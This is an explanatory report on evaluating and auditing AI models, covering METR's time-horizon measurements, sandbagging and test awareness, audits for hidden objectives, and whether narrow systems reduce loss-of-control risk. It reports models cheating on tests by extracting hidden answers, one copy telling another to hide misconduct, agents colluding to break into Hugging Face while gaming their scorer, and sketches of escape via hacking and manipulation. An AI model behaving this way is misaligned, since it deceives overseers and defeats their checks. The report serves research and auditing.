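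Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locked models differ from real models in which elicitation might fail naturally, so the same methods may not work as well on those. Demonstrations also have to come from someone who can do the task. If a model could do something that no expert can, testers would have to rely on scoring its attempts.

### A measurement at its ceiling

METR's best-known test measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

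METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same ones. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

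The method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. When a model fails so few long tasks, small changes in the analysis also affect the estimate more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less.

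In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

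The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

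The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems sensible for a firm that wants to know whether the model will do a job properly. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at the intended tasks, though the attempts themselves would interest someone worried about hacking. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

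METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information for the evaluation, it had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

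METR then built a harder test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

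The new test also includes work that is hard to score automatically, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who had seen only the programming results would have expected the models to do better on these tasks.

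Longer tasks don't remove every source of error. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length, even if only a few tried. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty. The trend appears much more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be as low as 17 or as high as 92.

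Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even an accurate horizon would be a poor guide to real work. He uses a stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. On METR's chart, this reached four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In data from inside AI companies, it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google.

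Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam calculates that horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so a tenfold difference in timing can't explain the whole gap. The figures still aren't directly comparable, because staff choose which tasks to give a model and may describe them badly.

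Naam's figures are probably the better guide for a manager planning next month's work, but they are less reassuring about misuse. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, so hacking is more like the tidy tasks in a benchmark than like ordinary office work.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, even with good prompts. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. A developer might train a model to sandbag to avoid regulation, or the behavior might develop in training without anyone intending it.

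Models can sometimes tell they are being tested, perhaps because the problem is unusually neat or the company in it is obviously invented. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

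OpenAI found incidents of misbehaviour in its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR considered it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more serious problems too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

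OpenAI's results for Astra raise this difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did.

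This could be a real improvement, since a fall from 48 percent to zero is hard to attribute to chance in any reasonably large test. But if the zero came from 100 independent runs, the upper limit would still be 3 percent. That limit would apply only to situations like those in the test, and not if Astra recognised the test and behaved differently elsewhere. METR argues that testing a model before release can't settle such questions, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems. Inspecting a model's internals may also help.

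### How breadth can help a tester

A general-purpose model that does well on one task tends to do well on others, so each test provides some evidence about tasks that nobody has tried. Evaluators don't have this advantage with a credit-scoring model, which has only one ability to measure.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of public models on standard benchmarks. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in their scores. Simple benchmarks could also be used to predict how well stronger models, such as GPT-4, would do as agents.

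In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. They describe what each question demands on a set of scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each demand from 0 to 5, using 18 sets of written criteria (*Scales++*, 2025). They then use the tested model's right and wrong answers to measure its ability on the same scales.

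Suppose a new question needs level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in natural science. A model with abilities of 3 and 5 will probably fail, and its quantitative reasoning is the likely reason. Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, to make such predictions, including for benchmarks it has not seen. They also account for how easy the answer is to guess. An average score alone couldn't explain the failure or predict which questions the model would get wrong.

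Cruder predictions are already in use. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five more points on this index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for Astra. By that rule, Astra's horizon should be about 1.7 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR did something similar when it used other benchmarks to judge GPT-5.6 Sol.

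However, a single overall score can hide important differences. Lee gives Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher for software engineering, at 167. A firm that chose a programming assistant by overall score would pick Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, even though Astra scores lower for software engineering.

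The predictions also depend on a new model resembling earlier ones, and data filtering deliberately makes it differ. Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost knowledge of medicine but kept other subjects, so their scores on those subjects would have greatly overstated what they knew about medicine. Conversely, a developer could train a model so heavily on one dangerous subject that its general scores would understate the risk.

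Ability also does not predict whether a model will refuse. The two medical models built on the same version of Llama gave unsafe answers at very different rates, and general knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

A prediction can still help a tester spot a faulty measurement. If a model's other results suggest that it should get 70 percent on a chemistry test and it gets 40, the tester has a reason to try better prompts and fine-tuning before accepting the lower score. The shortfall might come from filtered training data, a poor set-up or deliberate underperformance. Giving the model a few demonstrations may be enough to show whether it already had the ability.

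## Can an auditor find out what a model was trained to do?

Capability tests show what a model can do when a tester brings out its best performance. An auditor may also want to know what training has inclined the model to do. For example, any good language model can write a recipe that contains chocolate, but a capability test can't show whether training has taught a particular model to add chocolate to recipes that don't need it.

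Marks and colleagues built a model with flaws of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught it 52 false claims about which answers get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One claim, listed in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), was that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model further to conceal what it had learned.

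Researchers call such a tendency a hidden objective, meaning a goal the model pursues that can differ from the quantity that training improved. To check whether audit methods work, they use models with a deliberately added flaw, which they call model organisms after the flies and mice that biologists study.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by what the developer gives the auditor. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the parameters) and internal activity, and can fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor records of how the developer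 built the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

They mention earlier versions of the weights only as one example of useful records. Later work suggests that the model before fine-tuning should have its own row.

| What the auditor has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Behaviour on the questions the auditor thinks to ask |
| Output probabilities | Tendencies too weak to show up in the answers |
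| Weights | Internal activity, and tests that involve fine-tuning |
| The model before fine-tuning | What fine-tuning changed, as opposed to what was already there |
| Training data and records | Likely causes of a problem, and ideas for what to test |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system, and the same methods work whatever is inside it. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues warned that the results depend on which questions the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

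An auditor might want to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With access only to outputs, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions tried. With access to the weights, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information on which to base the flattery, which would be stronger evidence than any number of answers that show no flattery. But the classifier would seldom fail on a large language model, which probably does represent what users have told it about themselves.

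Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a restricted interface, or at the developer's own offices, as nuclear inspectors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for deep and secure access and proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading companies.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

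*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an auditor could learn about a model's fine-tuning from the original and fine-tuned models, without seeing the fine-tuning data. The study used 33 model organisms, fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

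The researchers first gave both models the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the internal activity halfway through each network at each of the first five tokens. They then subtracted one from the other and averaged the result over all the passages:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one token. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the original model's averages were 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and the fine-tuned model's were 0.9, 1.1 and 0.5, the difference would be 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The passages might be about football or the weather, so their content doesn't explain the rise in the first number, and fine-tuning must have raised it regardless of topic.

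The researchers then turned the difference into words by inserting it into the model while the model processed a simple pattern of repeated words, and recording which words the model predicted next. For the organism that preferred cats, the predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a magnified version of the difference to the model's activity while it wrote. When they asked this organism for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cozy cat coffee.

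Finally, they gave these words and altered answers to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also ask both models five questions before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. A second language model scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher scores required details, such as the particular false facts.

The agent earned a mark of at least 2 for 91 percent of the organisms. A similar agent without the comparison did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. For marks of at least 4, the figures were 30 percent and 1 percent. Minder and colleagues therefore describe their agent as more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and over 30 times as good at finding details. The second ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the weaker agent's score was close to zero and the better agent still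 missed the details of most organisms.

An auditor might have only the pretrained model, from before the developer trained it to chat. The researchers tested this case with five sets of false facts in two models, and the agent did about as well.

### Why broader training is harder to read

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. To check this, they replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's. Three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of those three predicted ordinary text better.

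If this is right, more varied training should leave less of a trace, and it did when the researchers added ordinary web text to the invented documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten invented ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average mark no longer rose above 2 for any model. Some of this drop occurred because the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model.

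The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot covers many subjects, and it left little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a whole field fell between chatbots and narrowly trained models. So an auditor could probably tell that a firm had fine-tuned a model only on cake recipes, but would find it much harder to tell what a large developer's months of varied training had taught the model.

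Other methods can find traces that this one misses. Kocher and colleagues, who include Minder, compare the two models' outputs instead of their internal activity. At each point in an ordinary text, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The method subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 or so tokens that gained most. It repeats this at about 30,000 points and counts how often each token appears on the list. If "cake" often appears for passages about football, the fine-tuning may have involved cake.

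This method found more relevant tokens than the earlier one at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document. A variant that groups tokens by the contexts in which they gain also separated two subjects in one model, false facts about cakes and about computer code. Separating subjects this way would help a buyer who knows a fine-tuned model's declared purpose check for an undeclared one.

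*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) also used only output probabilities. Its method exaggerated the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original as the fine-tuned model wrote, and recovered implanted facts that a method using internal activity had described only vaguely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model comparing two models' answers did about as well as a method that examined their internal features.

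Having the original model therefore seems to matter more than having the weights, at least when fine-tuning was narrow. Outside auditors often have neither. If a company publishes only its finished chatbot, they can't compare it with the original model.

### Blind audits of hidden objectives

In a fairer test, the auditors don't know what they are looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams, and three found its hidden objective. This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But the test involved only one model, and finding the general objective is easier than listing all 52 claims.

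Kocher and colleagues applied their comparison to a public copy of that model, built on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One automatic pass over web text picked out tokens related to at least a third of the claims. These included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, which relate to different claims. The most common token was "AI", which points to the overall theme. When they used Spanish text, the comparison picked out colour words, matching a claim about colour words in Spanish answers.

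These tokens are only hints. An auditor can't tell from "chocolate" whether the model adds chocolate or avoids it, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a claim about reassuring students that math can be difficult. The researchers also had the list of claims when they looked for matches. An auditor without the list would have to turn each token into a guess and test it.

AuditBench tests this kind of work on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All the models then received either a milder or a stronger form of training not to confess.

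The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most trials it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
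| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | Outputs | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only the model's outputs, but some of them bypass the normal chat format, which ordinary customers may not be able to do. The tools that used internal activity helped on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

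The models' training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest, whose models had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Access to a model's weights can still help an auditor. In one group, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. A tool that picks out features of the model's internal activity raised this to 8, and a second model trained to describe that activity raised it to 14. Two of the output-based helpers reached 15. In other cases, a tool found good evidence and the agent ignored it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool pointed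 to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have used this evidence.

None of the internal tools in AuditBench compared the model with its original, either. Independent researchers reported such a comparison in a reply to Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*. They had each model write many completions, then picked out those to which it assigned a much higher probability than a trusted model did. An agent with this tool detected 73 percent of the hidden behaviours on average. The researchers were still preparing the result for publication, but it fits the other evidence in favour of comparisons.

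AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behavior, because every model in it has one. Taylor and colleagues' audit for deliberate underperformance covered five models, including three that weren't underperforming. In up to 160 hours of work without retraining the models, the auditors classified only one correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three of the others. The opposing team had given those three odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

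### Whether the test models are realistic

Most of these methods have been shown to work only on narrow model organisms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports reliable results from another method of comparing internal activity, but it tested the method on ten organisms of much the same kinds as Minder's. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

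Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion, and used seven training methods for each quirk. For the most realistic method, they used OLMo, a model whose developers have published all its training data. They rewrote or added examples in one of OLMo's original training stages and reran that stage, so the model learned the quirk alongside everything else in that stage.

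The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find. Even so, the success of the audit methods depended heavily on how a model had learned its quirk. The realistic versions were often harder to audit than the usual ones, and models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model organism's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, the order of difficulty varied with the quirk, the audit method and the underlying model. These models had only about a billion parameters, so an auditor can't use the results to decide how far to discount a success rate for a commercial model.

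Narrow training can also make a model harder to audit. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, and their conversation score was 85.7 percent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method that compares good and bad answers. In the models that recovered most, a tool that turns internal activity into words also became better at revealing the rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that auditors sometimes fail on a model organism because the training that created it also damaged it.

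They also built organisms with flaws that a hospital would want to find, including one that favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A medical model could learn such a bias from ordinary records without anyone intending it. An investigating agent was again more successful on models that had kept more of their general abilities.

Arcadia Alignment found a different kind of damage in smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen. The documents that taught these models their behaviours described a fictional AI system and the company that made it. The models named the system or the company in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions, even though the researchers had removed the instruction to play the system. When asked what inspired an author to write a book, one model credited the fictional system's habit of praising people.

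One of the AuditBench researchers replied that their main results came from the Llama versions, and another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. But such leaks could help explain why asking models to continue a text worked so well in AuditBench, where it succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on document-trained models. A model that acquired a harmful goal during broad training would have no such documents to repeat.

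### Inspecting the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the cause of a behaviour, which is much easier when the dataset is small. One person could read the 6,000 examples in the insecure code experiment in about 100 hours, at a minute each. The training set that O'Brien and colleagues filtered had 550 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, with four tokens to every three words, reading it would take nearly 14,000 years of full-time work.

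Programs can search a collection of that size, but only for what someone has thought to look for. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used training sets, where earlier users had overlooked them. Classifiers also make mistakes, as the filters for dangerous biology did.

Reading a random sample is a poor substitute for reading everything, because the sample can rule out a large share of dangerous text and still miss a dangerous amount. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing about a dangerous subject. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 percent of all the documents could still be about it. If those documents are of average length, they would contain up to 550 million tokens, more than the 300 million tokens of retraining that O'Brien's filtered models resisted.

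Documentation can fill some of the gap if developers describe where the data came from and what they removed. Casper and colleagues note that a short public summary is far less informative than full records. For instance, an auditor who knows that only one group wrote the training examples can test for that group's biases.

A small training set can still mislead someone who reads all of it. The organism that preferred cats had trained on lists of numbers that never mentioned cats. Minder's agent identified the preference from the difference in internal activity, without asking the model any questions. A fine-tuned model has also trained on a vast dataset before the small one.

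For a task-specific system trained from scratch, the small set is all of the training data. A program can count every loan in a bank's records by age, income and outcome, and an auditor can check which kinds of applicants are missing. The same check on CoinRun's training levels would have shown, before anyone tested the agent, that the coin was always at the end of the level.

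## Which dangers does a narrow system avoid, and which remain?

An audit can miss a hidden objective, so it helps to know how much harm a system could do if it had one. A chess program with a bad objective might lose on purpose, while a general agent with access to a company's computers could do far more harm. People who recommend narrow systems for safety are mostly worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

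### Why escaping control takes many skills

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system needs three things to pose a risk of loss of control: intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it), affordances (the actions it can take in the world) and goal-directedness (a tendency to favour some outcomes over others). Each is a matter of degree, and they think removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

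Narrow training limits a system's intelligence. Bengio and colleagues sketch how a system might escape control by gathering resources, then gaining influence through manipulation or hacking, and then disempowering people. This would take skill in deception, persuasion, programming and long-term planning. Programs that play chess, predict protein structures or find cancer in scans don't need any of these skills to outperform people at those tasks.

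Suppose AlphaFold had somehow learned to favour outcomes in which it stayed switched on. It has learned nothing about computers or the people who run them, and its only output is a set of coordinates, so the worst it could do on its own is predict the wrong shape for a protein.

A system may have several ways to escape, and to be safe it has to lack something essential to each. For example, one way might need hacking and planning, and another might need persuasion and planning. A system that can't plan can't use either, but one that lacks only persuasion can still use the first. A model trained only in cybersecurity would therefore not be very reassuring, even though its subject is narrow.

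The argument is based on reasoning about what escape would require, and nobody has tested it experimentally. It applies only to systems with narrow capabilities, not to general models whose permitted use is narrow.

### General agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working on test tasks in an isolated environment. No person directed the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

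Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem mainly to have been looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

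The agents combined hacking skill with several days of planning, divided up the work, and pressured one another to help. This fits the argument that general agents are dangerous because they have many skills at once. But neither report compares these agents with a narrow system, so the incident doesn't show that a narrow one would have been safe. A model trained only in cybersecurity might have had the skills used to do most of the damage. OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards for these tests, so the incident is weak evidence about how often its public products would behave this way.

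OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to a much older program's, which learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Both are reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The racing program's narrowness didn't prevent this, but it confined the consequences to the game.

### Using a safe general system to train narrow ones

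Bengio and colleagues suggest having a safe general system write the training examples for a narrow one, which would keep some of the benefit of broad training. For instance, the general system could write millions of examples about battery chemistry and none about persuasion or hacking. The narrow system might then design batteries better than any chemist, but it could not escape human control by itself.

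The general system would be a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely an answer is to be true without pursuing goals or remembering earlier questions. Its proponents argue that it would lack the goal-directedness needed for loss of control, even though it would know a great deal.

Bengio and colleagues also warn about narrow agents that try to preserve themselves. Agents with complementary skills, such as hacking and persuasion, might collude, and a single agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They therefore consider systems that aren't agents the safest. For narrow agents, they recommend also limiting the available actions and having a Scientist AI check each proposed action for possible harm.

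The larger difficulty is that nobody has built the safe general system. The paper is a research plan, and it notes that researchers have tried the proposed methods only on small theories about particular subjects. If developers had a general system they could trust, they would already have solved much of the problem, and narrow systems would mostly be an extra precaution.

Training examples can also pass on preferences unrelated to their subject. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference. Such preferences generally passed only between models that shared the same starting model. A narrow system trained from scratch would probably avoid this problem, but one fine-tuned from a copy of the general system might not.

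### Specialised parts and bounded services

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make four arguments for specialised systems, drawn from computer security, engineering, economics and sociology.

The security argument for narrow systems is that large general models give attackers more opportunities. More parameters make it harder to protect private training data and to keep out examples planted by an attacker. Longer inputs give users more room to write prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Varied data also make planted examples harder to spot, because many legitimate examples are unusual too.

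The engineering argument for narrow systems is that people can build a complicated system from small parts, each with a clearly defined job and only the access it needs. For example, a translation program needs text but not a webcam or an internet connection. Limiting its access limits the damage someone could do by taking it over. Separate teams can also test each part thoroughly. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, does so little that researchers could study it for decades, and software everywhere now relies on it.

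From economics, they cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers produced more when each did only one or a few of eighteen operations. For sociology, they observe that specialists form professional bodies that set standards and settle disputes. They contrast this with company towns, where one employer also ran the shops, schools and houses, and often couldn't provide everything it had promised.

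The first two arguments are more relevant to safety than the pin factory or the company town, though they concern attacks and faults more than a system that escapes control. Bengio and colleagues want to limit what the system knows, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues define narrowness differently. They call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it for only a few kinds of task, even if it has trillions of parameters.

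Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also limits the task rather than the knowledge. He proposes meeting people's needs with many AI services, each with a bounded job. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding without an all-purpose agent.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system may need to know history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. He argues that training for both quality and efficiency would penalize computation spent on anything else, so even a system with vast knowledge would have no reason to make long-term plans.

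This proposal is easier to reconcile with the success of broad training, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If a system has dangerous knowledge, someone may be able to use that knowledge by changing the task. The single-purpose assistants that answered reworded off-topic questions show how easily users can divert a general model from its assigned task, although a system trained only to translate might be harder to divert. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous general agents easier to develop.

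### Dangers that need no general intelligence

A system with no goals can still help a person who has harmful ones. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but argues that biological weapons and large cyberattacks do not. An expert who wants to build a weapon can already plan, buy equipment and avoid attention, and may need an AI system only for one difficult piece of science.

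Not all of the article's examples support this. It mentions GPT-4o's extreme flattery of users and its possible role in several suicides, but GPT-4o is a general model. The science examples are more convincing.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company used software that proposed new molecules and scored them as possible medicines. The score normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic, but for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons.

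The researchers made none of these molecules, and the predictions for the new ones may have been wrong. Making a chemical weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill that software doesn't supply. Still, the software became dangerous without any new subject or ability, because the toxicity predictions that help chemists avoid toxic molecules can also help someone look for them. Training it on a narrower range of data would not remove this problem unless it also removed the ability to predict toxicity.

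Biological design models, which predict or propose proteins, genes and other biological material, raise a similar concern, though most can't hold a conversation. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink argues that general chatbots could help more people cause harm at levels already possible by explaining things to them, while design models could increase the harm that experts can cause.

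Recent assessments disagree more about how close this possibility is than about whether it exists. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the US National Academies (2025) concluded that existing tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch. They added that someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

Later that year, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. They can't infect people, and the researchers based them on a well-studied natural virus, so the result doesn't contradict the National Academies' assessment. But it suggests that such assessments can go out of date quickly.

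The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, 2025) assessed 57 tools and put 13 in the category that most urgently needed action. Eight of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download. These ratings are expert judgements about possible misuse and don't mean that anyone has used the tools to cause harm. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but that exclusion is hard to enforce once people can download and retrain a model.

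Narrow systems also cause harm that nobody intends. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

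The program predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Limiting its data or output would not have helped, because it already had a single task and produced a single score.

A system can affect who hears about a job without any knowledge of employment law. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and chose the same broad audience for each. Facebook's system decided which people in that audience saw them. The people shown advertisements for supermarket cashiers were 85 percent women, while those shown advertisements for taxi companies were about 75 percent Black.

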